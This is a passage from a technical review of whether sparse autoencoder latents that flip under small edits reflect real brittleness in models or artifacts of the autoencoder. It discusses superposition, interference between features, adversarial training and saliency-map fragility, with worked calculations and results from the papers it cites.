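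Some evidence suggests that language models are fairly stable under rewording. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) scores how well two models' representations agree on which of 750 sentences are similar. Giving one model paraphrases lowered the score only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the word order lowered it to 0.22. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measures the similarity of 42 models' responses to open-ended prompts. Similarity averaged 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to a prompt and its paraphrases.

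These results are evidence against the idea that a paraphrase disrupts most of what a model represents. But both scores summarize whole representations or whole responses, so many individual features could flip without lowering them much. The first score also measures only what two models have in common, so it would miss a feature that only one of them has. In the first layer, scrambled sentences scored better than paraphrases, so early representations seem to depend more on which words are present than on their order.

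### Flips that leave the output unchanged

Latents that flip while the model's answer stays the same may still track brittleness in the model, because two inputs can lead to the same answer through different computations. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on five phrasings of an instruction to count repeated tokens. Two of them led to the correct answer, 10. Before one of the later layers, however, the activation corresponded most closely to the digits "10" under one phrasing and to "8" under the other. A latent that tracked this intermediate count would correctly differ between the two phrasings.

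The example also shows that rewording can change what a model does. The model's answer was 14 for the original phrasing and 8 for the other two.

*Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (2022) gives a similar example from an older text classifier. The classifier's prediction stayed the same after a small edit to the text, but the word an explanation method ranked as most important changed from "clever" to "cinema". This is weaker evidence because the explanation method itself could be unstable.

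A coarse measure of the output can also miss a change that a finer one would detect. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) keeps the SAE fixed and stores the model's weights at lower precision. Perplexity, a summary of how well a model predicts text, can then miss changes in the latents. Retraining can't explain these changes because the SAE was fixed, but its encoder could still have amplified a slight shift in the activations.

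Stable output is therefore some evidence for a decomposition artifact, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the researcher measured. An unchanged one-word answer is weak evidence. Unchanged probabilities for all possible next tokens, at the edited position and every later one, would be much stronger evidence. Even then, the next few layers could have responded to the change before later layers cancelled its effect.

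### What makes a dictionary accurate

The premise that an accurate dictionary tracks the features a model relies on is true by definition if "accurate" means exactly that, but then nobody can assume that a given SAE is accurate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that researchers commonly interpret latents as features the model uses, but this interpretation is a working assumption.

In practice, researchers judge accuracy by other standards. One is how closely the SAE rebuilds the activation. Another, used in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), is how closely the model's output matches the original when the rest of the model receives the rebuilt activation ĥ. An SAE could do well on both and still miss a feature that matters on only a few inputs.

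The training objective gives a reason to expect such gaps. A JumpReLU SAE minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of λ for every active latent. Suppose a feature has strength s on some input, and its direction is perpendicular to those of the other active latents. Using a latent for it removes s² from the error and adds λ to the penalty, which lowers the loss only if s² exceeds λ. If λ is 0.25, a latent for a feature of strength 0.4 would remove only 0.16 from the error, so the feature should stay in the SAE's error term, even if later layers respond strongly to it.

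An SAE could be especially likely to miss brittle features. In Goh's analysis of simple image features, a feature is brittle when images vary little along its direction. If activations also vary little along the directions of brittle features, capturing those directions reduces the SAE's reconstruction error least.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adversarial perturbations made for an unmodified model transferred less well to a version whose activations passed through an SAE, and that sparser SAEs weakened them more. Sparse reconstruction may leave out some of the signal these perturbations use. If so, an SAE's latents could be stable because it omits the model's brittle features, which would make it a less accurate representation of the model.

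*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that what an SAE omits also depends on its design, because each type of SAE builds in assumptions about how the model encodes concepts, and these affect which concepts it can detect. A defender of the argument can reply that it needs only one brittle feature with an accurate latent, not a complete dictionary. One such latent is enough to show that fragility doesn't prove a fault, but not to explain why so many latents flip.

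### An accurate latent with the wrong label

Suppose a latent labeled "legal text" switches off when someone replaces "pursuant to" with "under" in a contract. The text is still legal, so the latent no longer matches its label. The model could have a feature for stock legal phrases that it uses to predict formal wording, and that feature could switch off after the edit. The latent would then be faithful to the model, and the label would be wrong. Alternatively, the model could have a broader feature for legal text that stays on after the edit, in which case the error is in the latent.

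Li and colleagues mostly test whether latents match their concept labels. They assume that every text has a true set of concepts and judge an SAE by how well its latents match that set. They describe robustness as reflecting "the fidelity of concept labeling". By that standard, a latent that accurately tracks a brittle feature of the model still fails. Their results may therefore be a good reason not to use latents to detect meaning, even if every change in a latent matches a change in the model. They suggest using their attacks to filter out unreliable latents. This would help someone who wants to know what a text is about, but it could remove the latents that show where the model itself is brittle.

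Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the label "reasoning feature", which researchers often give to latents. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents whose activity differed most between worked-out reasoning and ordinary text. They then inserted a few of each latent's top words or phrases into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, between 45 and 90% of the latents became significantly more active. These figures include small effects. In the combination with 45%, only 23% of the latents showed a large effect.

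Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the remaining latents. Gemini wrote non-reasoning text that activated the latents and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None qualified as a genuine reasoning latent, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test was strict, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each latent. Latents for other broad concepts might fail it too.

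These latents may still track something the model uses. When Ma and colleagues strengthened one of them, the model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. The intervention clearly affected the model, although a strong intervention can also do general damage.

Ma and colleagues also offer a theory of why sparsity favors such cues. They treat an activation during reasoning as the sum of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a component that varies with how the reasoning is phrased:

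h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the cue's direction, and g is random variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. The simplified SAE has a latent for every direction, and its loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the latent values. This penalty sets any value below λ/2 to zero and shrinks the others by λ/2.

For example, let a and b both be 1, spread the variation over 100 directions, and set λ to 0.4. Each of the 100 values is typically about 0.1, so nearly all are below the cut-off of 0.2 and become zero. Their theorem implies that at most about 5% of the varying component's squared length survives. The cue falls only from 1 to 0.8.

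This complicates the argument from a brittle model. Deleting one word can remove a cue, while a component spread over many directions could survive. If the model uses both, the autoencoder's latents will mostly represent the brittle cue. They will then make the model look more brittle than it is, even if each one is accurate.

Researchers can also test a latent's label by changing the property it names. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match the latents of image models to concepts that people have marked in the images. They then alter one attribute of an image and check that the matching latent responds in the expected direction and that others don't. A flip in the matching latent can therefore confirm its label. Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse on this test.

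### The precedent of saliency maps

Researchers had a similar debate about saliency maps, which score each pixel of an image by how much a slight change to it would affect the classifier's score for its chosen class. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 correctly classified photographs and searched for small perturbations that change the map but not the predicted class. In a picture of a truck, one perturbation moved the most important region to a cloud above the truck. Even with random noise of 8 steps on the 255-step scale, the original and new maps shared less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels.

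Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the method is broken. The map correctly describes how sensitive the network is at each of the two images, and that sensitivity differs because the network itself is fragile. If S(x) is the score for the chosen class, the map comes from its gradient, ∇S(x). After a small perturbation δ,

change in the gradient ≈ Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how S curves. For a linear classifier H is zero, so no perturbation can change the map.

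Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. For instance, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its map looked like that of a cat photograph. The classifier's answers never changed, and its output typically moved by only about 0.001. They explain this with the surface formed by all images that give the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it can turn sharply over a short distance if the surface is strongly curved. For maps rescaled to length 1, they prove that

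change in the map ≤ (largest curvature) × (distance along the surface)

The proof covers networks with smooth activation functions. A ReLU network has sharp kinks instead, where the gradient can jump.

Other work also attributes the problem to the model. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) finds that classifiers more robust to adversarial perturbations have saliency maps that are easier to interpret. However, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that two functions can agree on all realistic inputs and still have very different gradients in directions that lead away from those inputs. A correct map may therefore still mislead, because it may describe sensitivity that never affects the classifier's answers on ordinary images.

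Saliency maps and SAE latents both measure something inside the model, so a faithful measurement has to change when the measured quantity does. But a saliency map describes how the model would respond to a further change in its input, while a latent describes a property of the current activation. Curvature can make the response to a further change unstable while the model's current answer stays the same. This doesn't show that the features behind latents are unstable too.

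The parallel fails because an SAE has its own trained weights. A gradient depends only on the model and the input, so computing it ten times gives the same map. But in *SALVE* (2025), ten autoencoders trained on the same image model from different random starting points each learned a distinct set of latents. Yet suppressing the main latent for a class had nearly the same effect on the classifier in all ten cases, so the sets seem to have captured similar information in different ways. The cut-offs are also part of the SAE, and so is the competition between latents, which Huang and colleagues say causes many flips in TopK SAEs. Ghorbani and colleagues could defend saliency maps by pointing to the definition of a gradient, but no definition guarantees that a latent is correct.

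Dombrowski and colleagues also make explanation maps steadier without changing the classifier. They compute the map from a copy of the classifier in which a smoother curve replaces each ReLU, and this largely restores the original map of a manipulated image. However, the new map shows the sensitivity of the smoothed copy, not exactly that of the classifier. A steadier SAE could likewise hide changes that the model responds to.

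### Artifacts as a third possibility

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* that some non-robust features may be artifacts, which are systematic patterns created by the interaction between an instrument and the world. The debate about these features often assumes that they are either real patterns in the data or noise. The Doppler effect is one example of an artifact. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn hasn't changed. Someone who doesn't know the cause will wrongly conclude that it has, but weather forecasters who understand the effect can use it to measure speed.

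Of Buckner's examples, the Gibbs phenomenon is the most like an SAE. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a signal with a jump, the sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Similarly, the earlier JumpReLU latent that fell from 0.6 to zero reliably marks the crossing of the threshold but overstates the change.

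Artifacts can arise in the model, which processes the text, or in the SAE, which processes the model's activations. If the model creates a misleading pattern and its later layers use it, a latent that tracks the pattern is faithful to the model. A latent's flip is a decomposition artifact only if the SAE creates it. Anyone who calls a fragile latent "an artifact" therefore has to specify whether the model or the SAE produced it.

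Buckner also considers reasons not to dismiss non-robust features as artifacts. Some animals see real color differences that most people can't, and a network may likewise detect real patterns that people can't. Buckner admits that "artifact" is hard to define, because whether a pattern counts as an error can depend on its use. The Gibbs overshoot, for example, might help someone time a heartbeat but mislead someone measuring its voltage. For SAEs, we can avoid part of this difficulty by asking whether the later layers respond to the change behind a flip. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, although whether a faithful flip is useful still does.

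Buckner recommends classifying non-robust features, identifying which network designs and settings produce each kind, and checking whether a feature appears under several different methods. For SAEs, the last suggestion means training several dictionaries on the same model. Agreement between dictionaries of one type would be limited evidence, because they share the assumptions that Hindupur and colleagues describe. Buckner also acknowledges that researchers who don't know what causes an artifact don't know which settings to vary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* proposes superposition as one possible cause inside the model.

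## Interference between features that share dimensions

When feature directions overlap in superposition, weak changes in many features can add up to what looks like a strong change in another. An SAE latent may then switch on even though its feature is absent. This flip is faithful to the model only if the model's own units also respond as if the feature were present, which the same interference can cause.

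### How small overlaps add up

Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions, h = Σ a_i v_i. Here v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, and a_i is the feature's strength on this input. The simplest way to read feature j is to take the dot product of h with v_j. Because v_j·v_j = 1, this gives

v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i)

where the sum covers every feature except j. The first term is the strength we want to know. The second is interference, in which each other feature contributes its strength times its overlap with v_j.

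Interference is usually small because few features are active at once. Suppose fifty features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, and each is active independently, at strength 1, on 1% of inputs. Each active feature adds 0.05 to the target's readout, so the interference reaches 0.4 only when at least eight are active together, which would happen on about one input in 27 million. Real features are often correlated, which makes large sums more common, but negative overlaps cancel some of the positive ones.

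An attacker can choose a combination that ordinary inputs almost never produce. If an edit activates all fifty features by just 0.2, the interference is

50 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Suppose the target feature is absent and a latent with a threshold of 0.4 reads the feature's direction. The latent turns on. A unit in the model's next layer reads the same direction but has its own threshold.

| Interference | Latent (threshold 0.4) | Model's unit | What happened |
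|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | On | On (threshold 0.3) | Faithful flip |
| 0.5 | On | Off (threshold 0.6) | Decomposition artifact |
| 0.35 | Off | On (threshold 0.3) | The model was fooled, but the latent didn't flip |

In the first row, the text lacks the property, but the model computes as if it were there, and the latent correctly reflects this. In the second row, only the SAE is wrong, at least as far as this unit is concerned. The activation is the same in both rows, so we can't tell the cases apart by examining it.

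The other latents may not reveal the cause either. If the fifty features barely overlap with each other and their latents have the same threshold of 0.4, a feature strength of 0.2 leaves all fifty latents off. The SAE would then show the new latent but none of the changes that produced it.

The latent and the unit may also read slightly different directions, which Shi and colleagues allow for in a more general form of the readout. If an edit changes each feature's strength by δ_i, the latent's pre-activation changes by Σ δ_i (w·v_i) and the unit's input by Σ δ_i (r·v_i), where w is the encoder row and r is the unit's weights. Both could measure the target perfectly when it is the only active feature, but receive different interference from other features.

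### How crowding makes attacks cheaper

The fifty changes in the example are individually small, but together they have a length of √50 × 0.2 ≈ 1.4, which is more than it would take to activate one feature fully. With so few overlapping features, it takes a large change to make a readout wrong through interference.

It becomes cheaper as the layer gets more crowded. If an attacker can change the other features by a total length of ε, the most interference they can add is

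ε × √(sum of the squared overlaps with the target).

Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on these overlaps. If N features share n dimensions and all their directions have length 1, the squared overlaps of a feature with the others must sum, on average, to at least N/n − 1. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, this minimum is 4, so the attacker can add 2ε of interference with a change of length ε. Interference of 0.5 then needs a change of length 0.25 rather than 1.4. No arrangement of the directions can bring the average below the bound, but the model can protect some features by giving others more overlap.

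### Evidence from toy models

Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and adversarial perturbations in 2022. Their toy networks compress a list of features and then rebuild it. Without superposition, the rebuilt value of the first feature depends only on that feature, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap. Each additional nonzero weight lets an attacker change the first feature's rebuilt value through another feature.

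Elhage and colleagues attacked these networks with perturbations up to 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Overfitting can't fully explain this vulnerability, because superposition remains the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. But they were reluctant to say how much of this applies to real networks, since other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

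*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. In networks with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, they varied how often each feature was present. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, and the two had a correlation of about 0.99 under the same kind of attack that Elhage and colleagues used. They then trained new networks on adversarial perturbations, and these networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the example they show, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

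Vulnerability depends on more than the number of features per dimension. It dropped sharply when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, as in the code h = f₁ − f₂. Some adversarially trained networks were also more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

### Predicting attacks from feature geometry

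If interference causes the vulnerability, the overlaps between features should predict which perturbations work. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tests this on an artificial classification task. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

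Let E be the matrix that maps an input to this layer, and let u_s and u_t be the directions from which the network reads the scores of the true class s and the wrong class t. A perturbation δ changes the difference between the two scores by

(u_t − u_s)·Eδ.

For a perturbation δ of fixed length, this is largest when δ points along Eᵀ(u_t − u_s). The best attack therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, by amounts that depend on how their directions overlap with u_t − u_s.

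Attacks found by an ordinary gradient search closely matched this prediction. The cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. Random perturbations had a similarity of about zero.

This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this form, with or without superposition, and a gradient search should find that attack. Shi and colleagues also point out that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

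The controls are more convincing. The correct answer is a simple sum, so Stevinson and colleagues could recompute it after every perturbation and exclude attacks that changed the correct class. When the layer had one dimension per class, the network learned perpendicular directions for the classes, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. In another test, they forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then didn't change the evidence for that class.

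Interference may also explain why attacks transfer between models. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on data with different correlations between classes. They measured how similarly the networks arranged their features, on a scale where 1 means identical, and how often an attack on one network worked on another.

| Correlations in the data | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
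|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Between pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Across all classes | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarities are for 6 classes in 2 dimensions. Without correlations, many arrangements work equally well, so different networks learn different ones. Strong correlations leave essentially one good arrangement, and attacks that exploit it work on almost every network.

### Evidence from full-size image models

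Real networks are harder to test because nobody knows their true features or can directly control how much those features overlap. Gorton and Lewis instead trained SAEs on ResNet18, an image classifier. If attacks work through interference, they should activate many features at once. In the classifier's last stage, ordinary images activated 126 latents on average and images altered by a multi-step attack activated 351, so the attack switched on an average of at least 225 latents.

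A single-step attack raised the average number of active latents only from 126 to 128, so not every perturbation activates hundreds of latents. In earlier stages, the multi-step attack raised the count by 23 to 39%. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference builds up with depth because features wrongly activated in one layer help activate others in the next.

However, the SAE learned its latents from ordinary images. A strong attack may push activations into regions where the encoder responds badly, which could also switch on many latents. The count can't separate the two explanations, because it includes false activations in the SAE as well as features that the classifier uses.

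An exploratory experiment by Stevinson and colleagues comes closer to separating them. They took images that had fooled CLIP, a large image model, passed the activations at one layer through an SAE, and gave the later layers only the SAE's reconstruction. If the latents had not captured the changes that fooled the model, using the reconstruction should have restored many of the correct answers.

| Layer | Accuracy on original images, with SAE | Accuracy on attacked images, with SAE |
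|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |
| 8 | 99% | 1% |
| 11 | 86% | 11% |

Stevinson and colleagues selected images that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, so accuracy without the SAE was 100% on the originals and 0% on the attacked images. With the SAE at layers 2, 5 and 8, the model still classified almost all the originals correctly and almost all the attacked images incorrectly. The latents must therefore have carried enough of the attack to keep misleading the model.

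This is good evidence that the model responds to some of the changes in the latents, but it doesn't identify which ones. A few faithful changes could be enough to cause the wrong answer while hundreds of other latents flip without any effect. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the model gave the same wrong answer with the SAE as without it.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. For each attack, they compared the effects on classes other than the true and target ones with the effects predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions and 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, concentrated the activations into fewer dimensions. As the number of dimensions holding most of the variation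 fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

But reducing the overlap between classes did not make the classifiers much more robust. With two dimensions, the average overlap was 0.61, and accuracy fell from 57.6% to 11.5% under attack. With ten dimensions, the overlap was only 0.12, but accuracy fell from 89.1% to 13.8%, a slightly larger proportional drop.

Stevinson and colleagues use these results to argue that the narrow layer does not make the network fragile simply by reducing its capacity. The results also suggest that interference at the output is not the main reason these classifiers are vulnerable. It influences which perturbation the attack finds, but the attack still succeeds when there is little of it, perhaps through interference in earlier layers, which this experiment did not measure, or through something unrelated to superposition. Stevinson and colleagues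 claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

### What adversarial training does to superposition

If superposition makes models vulnerable to attacks, training them to resist attacks might reduce it. Gorton and Lewis tested this on ResNet18 classifiers trained against attacks of different sizes. With the number of active latents held fixed, SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately for the more robust classifiers. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, since an SAE should do better when there are fewer features to represent and those features interfere less. They say they know of no other change that would explain the result.

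Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, ran a more controlled comparison on a language model. Two copies of GPT-2 Small received the same extra training on a billion tokens, except that one also trained on adversarial perturbations of its token vectors. An attack raised the ordinary copy's loss by 1.64 and the adversarially trained copy's by 0.36. Elimadi trained three SAEs on each copy. Each SAE had 12,288 latents, with an average of 32 active at once.

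The average reconstruction error was 1.1601 for the ordinary copy and 1.1293 for the robust one, a reduction of 2.65%. The gap was consistent across all three pairs of SAEs. The robust copy also activated 26% fewer latents on a task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence.

Reconstruction error changed little compared with the 78% reduction in damage from attacks. If reconstruction error is a good measure of superposition, most of the extra robustness probably came from something else. Elimadi also found that adversarial training concentrated the activations' variation in fewer directions. Such activations may be easier to reconstruct even if the features overlap as much as before, so this could be the alternative explanation that Gorton and Lewis couldn't identify. These measurements also used unattacked text, so they don't show whether the robust copy's latents flip less often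 when someone edits the input.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They estimate the effective number of features from how evenly a network's activity is spread over an SAE's latents. If p_i is latent i's share of the total activity, then

effective features = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

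Two equally active latents count as 2 features, but if one accounts for 90% of the activity, the two count as about 1.4. Dividing this count by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition.

The effect of adversarial training depended on the difficulty of the task and the capacity of the network. The number of effective features as much as doubled on tasks with two classes but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Very small networks lost features on every task, while large ones gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deepest layers.

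Bereska and colleagues conclude that their findings contradict the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. A network with spare capacity may become more robust by adding features, while one without it has to drop some. This could also explain why Gorton and Lewis got a different result on ResNet18, since their classifiers had to distinguish ImageNet's many classes, a much harder task than CIFAR-10.

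The conflict is partly about measurement. The formula measures how evenly a network uses its latents but has no term for the angles between their directions. A layer with spare dimensions can gain features without any of them overlapping. Even in a crowded layer, new features could point in directions that barely affect the output. Bereska and colleagues therefore show that robust networks can represent more features, but not that their features interfere more. They also warn that the count depends on the SAE and is best used for comparisons.

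### Which features a robust network drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested whether the features that networks drop are the non-robust ones. The experiment used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Elimadi made 30 features robust by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 non-robust by multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level of sparsity tested. At two of these levels, ordinary networks kept all 100 features.

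However, the setup makes this outcome likely. The attacks were about 10% as long as the average input, which a rough calculation puts at a length of 0.9 to 1.4 for the attack. No non-robust feature could exceed 0.2, so an attack could easily overwhelm it. The network's task was also to reconstruct the input rather than classify it, so "non-robust" here means weak, rather than predictive of a label but easy to reverse. Elimadi acknowledges that the definition is approximate.

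Elimadi also reports that features the network drops interfere more than those it keeps. But Elimadi counts a feature as dropped when its vector is shorter than 0.01, and rescales the vectors before measuring their overlap. The direction of such a short vector may be close to arbitrary, so the result is weak evidence that interference causes the network to drop features.

### Interference without overlapping features

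A model's units can pick up unrelated features even when no feature directions overlap. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove this in *Feature Purification* for a two-layer ReLU network trained on artificial data. Each input is a sparse combination of perpendicular feature directions, possibly with noise, and a weighted sum of the feature strengths determines its class.

After ordinary training, many neurons respond mainly to one feature, but their weights also contain small amounts of many others. Allen-Zhu and Li call this extra part a *dense mixture*. In a simplified form, the neuron's weights are

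r = v_j + Σ β_i v_i

where the β_i are small. Since the directions are perpendicular, the neuron's input is

r·h = a_j + Σ β_i a_i.

This is the interference formula with the β_i in place of the overlaps. If fifty of the β_i equal 0.05, activating those fifty features by 0.2 each adds 0.5 to the neuron's input, as before.

The mixtures do little harm on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the trained network is almost always right on such inputs but almost always wrong under a small adversarial perturbation, even with unlimited training data. Further adversarial training removes the mixtures from the weights and makes the network robust. They call this *feature purification* because the network keeps its existing features.

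In a further test on real image classifiers, adversarial training of a ResNet-34 raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to over 42%, but most neurons' weights still pointed in nearly the same direction as before. This fits the theory, though the proof doesn't cover networks of this depth.

Purification has a different implication for latents than superposition does. Suppose an SAE learned the perpendicular directions, so that w = v_j. In the example above, the latent for feature j would be zero while the neuron received 0.5. The model would be brittle, but this latent would not flip. A latent can therefore measure a feature accurately and still miss an error that arises when the model reads that feature.

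The theory's account of adversarial training also differs from what happens in Elimadi's toy networks, which drop features altogether. Both accounts could be right in their own settings. A network with too few dimensions may have to drop features, whereas one with perpendicular feature directions only needs to clean up how it reads them.

### Whether interference replaces non-robust features

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In the account by Ilyas and colleagues, perturbations reverse non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the right answer. The two accounts describe different things, although Gorton and Lewis's title makes them sound like alternatives. Interference describes how a network stores or reads its features.

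Any account based on interference has to explain the relabeled-dataset experiment, in which a new classifier trained on perturbed images with the wrong labels learned to recognize ordinary images. Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. Suppose a perturbation towards "deer" slightly activates fifty features that overlap with the deer direction. The new classifier can learn to associate those fifty with the label "deer", but this will help it recognize deer in ordinary photographs only if the features also tend to occur there. In that case, they are predictive patterns that a small perturbation can introduce, much as Ilyas and colleagues proposed.

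If the features overlap with "deer" only by accident, the new classifier should learn nothing useful from them. Gorton and Lewis describe the attacked features as related to the target only by their overlapping directions, which fits accidental overlap better. Their explanation of the experiment therefore works only if overlaps tend to follow relationships in the data.

There is some evidence that the overlaps between class directions at the output follow the data. In the vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained from scratch, classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had directions that were closer together. Networks with different random starting points also arranged their classes similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. But when the researchers started from a model already trained on millions of images, accuracy was close to 100% and the arrangement became random.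 The overlaps may therefore follow the data only when some classes are hard for the network to tell apart.

This suggests that interference can cause both kinds of brittleness in the earlier debate. When correlations in the data determine which features overlap, different models share the same weakness, and attacks transfer between them as they would with non-robust features. When the overlaps are accidental, the weakness is a quirk of one model. The transfer rates of 98% and 5% in the artificial task are close to these two extremes.

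Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of feature purification makes the connection more exact. The mixtures in the neurons' weights point along the weighted sum of features that determines the class. Without noise, that sum predicts the label perfectly on ordinary inputs, but a small perturbation can reverse the prediction. The mixtures therefore respond to what Ilyas and colleagues would call a useful, non-robust feature. Allen-Zhu and Li say their theorems strongly support Ilyas and colleagues' account.

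Neither explanation can fully replace the other. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, interference made networks vulnerable even though none of the small perturbations they counted as attacks changed the correct answer. A model without superposition could still rely on a pattern that varies little across the data and is easy to reverse, as in Goh's analysis.

### Interference from editing text

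Someone editing text can't set the strengths of fifty features independently, because even the smallest edit replaces a whole token. But a search can try many tokens and keep the one whose features happen to add up in the right direction.

For example, suppose that replacing a token at random adds normally distributed interference to a latent's pre-activation, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. About one token in 30,000 would then add 0.4 or more, which is about four tokens in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary of over 128,000. A search might find one of these tokens even though a handful of synonyms would almost never include one.

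This could help explain why the edits found by Li and colleagues changed the latents so much more than synonyms did. It also points to a limit of the simulation by Bolik and colleagues, which used random mixtures and so measured typical interference rather than how much a search can produce.

Interference could also explain why edits found on one language model had a weaker effect on another, since the two models may arrange their features in partly similar ways. A change of meaning could explain this too. To attribute a flip to interference, researchers would need to show that the latent's own feature was absent and that other features added up to its pre-activation. That requires knowing the true feature directions, which researchers know only in toy models.

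## Flips produced by the autoencoder

Interference can cause errors in both a latent and the model's own units. An SAE can also flip a latent when nothing the model uses has changed. The cause may be a cut-off, competition between latents, overlap between dictionary entries, or the approximation the encoder makes by computing every latent in one pass.

### The shortest movement that flips a latent

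A JumpReLU latent is on when its pre-activation, a = w·h + b, is above its threshold θ. To switch it off, an edit has to lower a by at least a − θ. If the edit moves the activation by Δh, the pre-activation changes by w·Δh. For a movement of a given length, this change is most negative when Δh points directly against w, where it equals −‖w‖ × ‖Δh‖. The shortest movement that switches the latent off therefore has length

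(a − θ) / ‖w‖.

For a latent that is off, the shortest movement that switches it on is (θ − a) / ‖w‖.

Suppose two latents both have a threshold of 1.00 and an encoder row of length 1. One has a pre-activation of 1.05 and the other has 5. Moving the autoencoder's input by 0.05 can switch off the first latent, but switching off the second requires moving the input by at least 4, which is 80 times as far.

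Few edits push the activation directly against w. In n dimensions, a random movement typically has about 1/√n of its length along any given direction, or about 1/28 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random movement would need a length of about 1.4 to have a typical effect of 0.05 on the first latent, and about 111 for an effect of 4 on the second. But an SAE has thousands of latents, and one movement can flip every latent that is close enough to its cut-off.

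A flip near the threshold may reflect a real change in the model, but it can also come from a very slight mismatch between the encoder and the model. Suppose w is about (1, 0.1) and a later unit uses only the first coordinate. An edit that lowers the second coordinate by 0.5 lowers the pre-activation by 0.05, which is enough to switch off the latent at 1.05 even though the later unit's input is unchanged. The latent at 5 would stay on unless the second coordinate fell by 40. Some of the near-threshold latents that Bolik and colleagues counted as lost may have switched off in this way.

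When the first latent switches off, JumpReLU drops its value from 1.05 directly to zero. If the latent's decoder column has length 1, the reconstructed activation moves 1.05 along that column, 21 times as far as the original activation moved.

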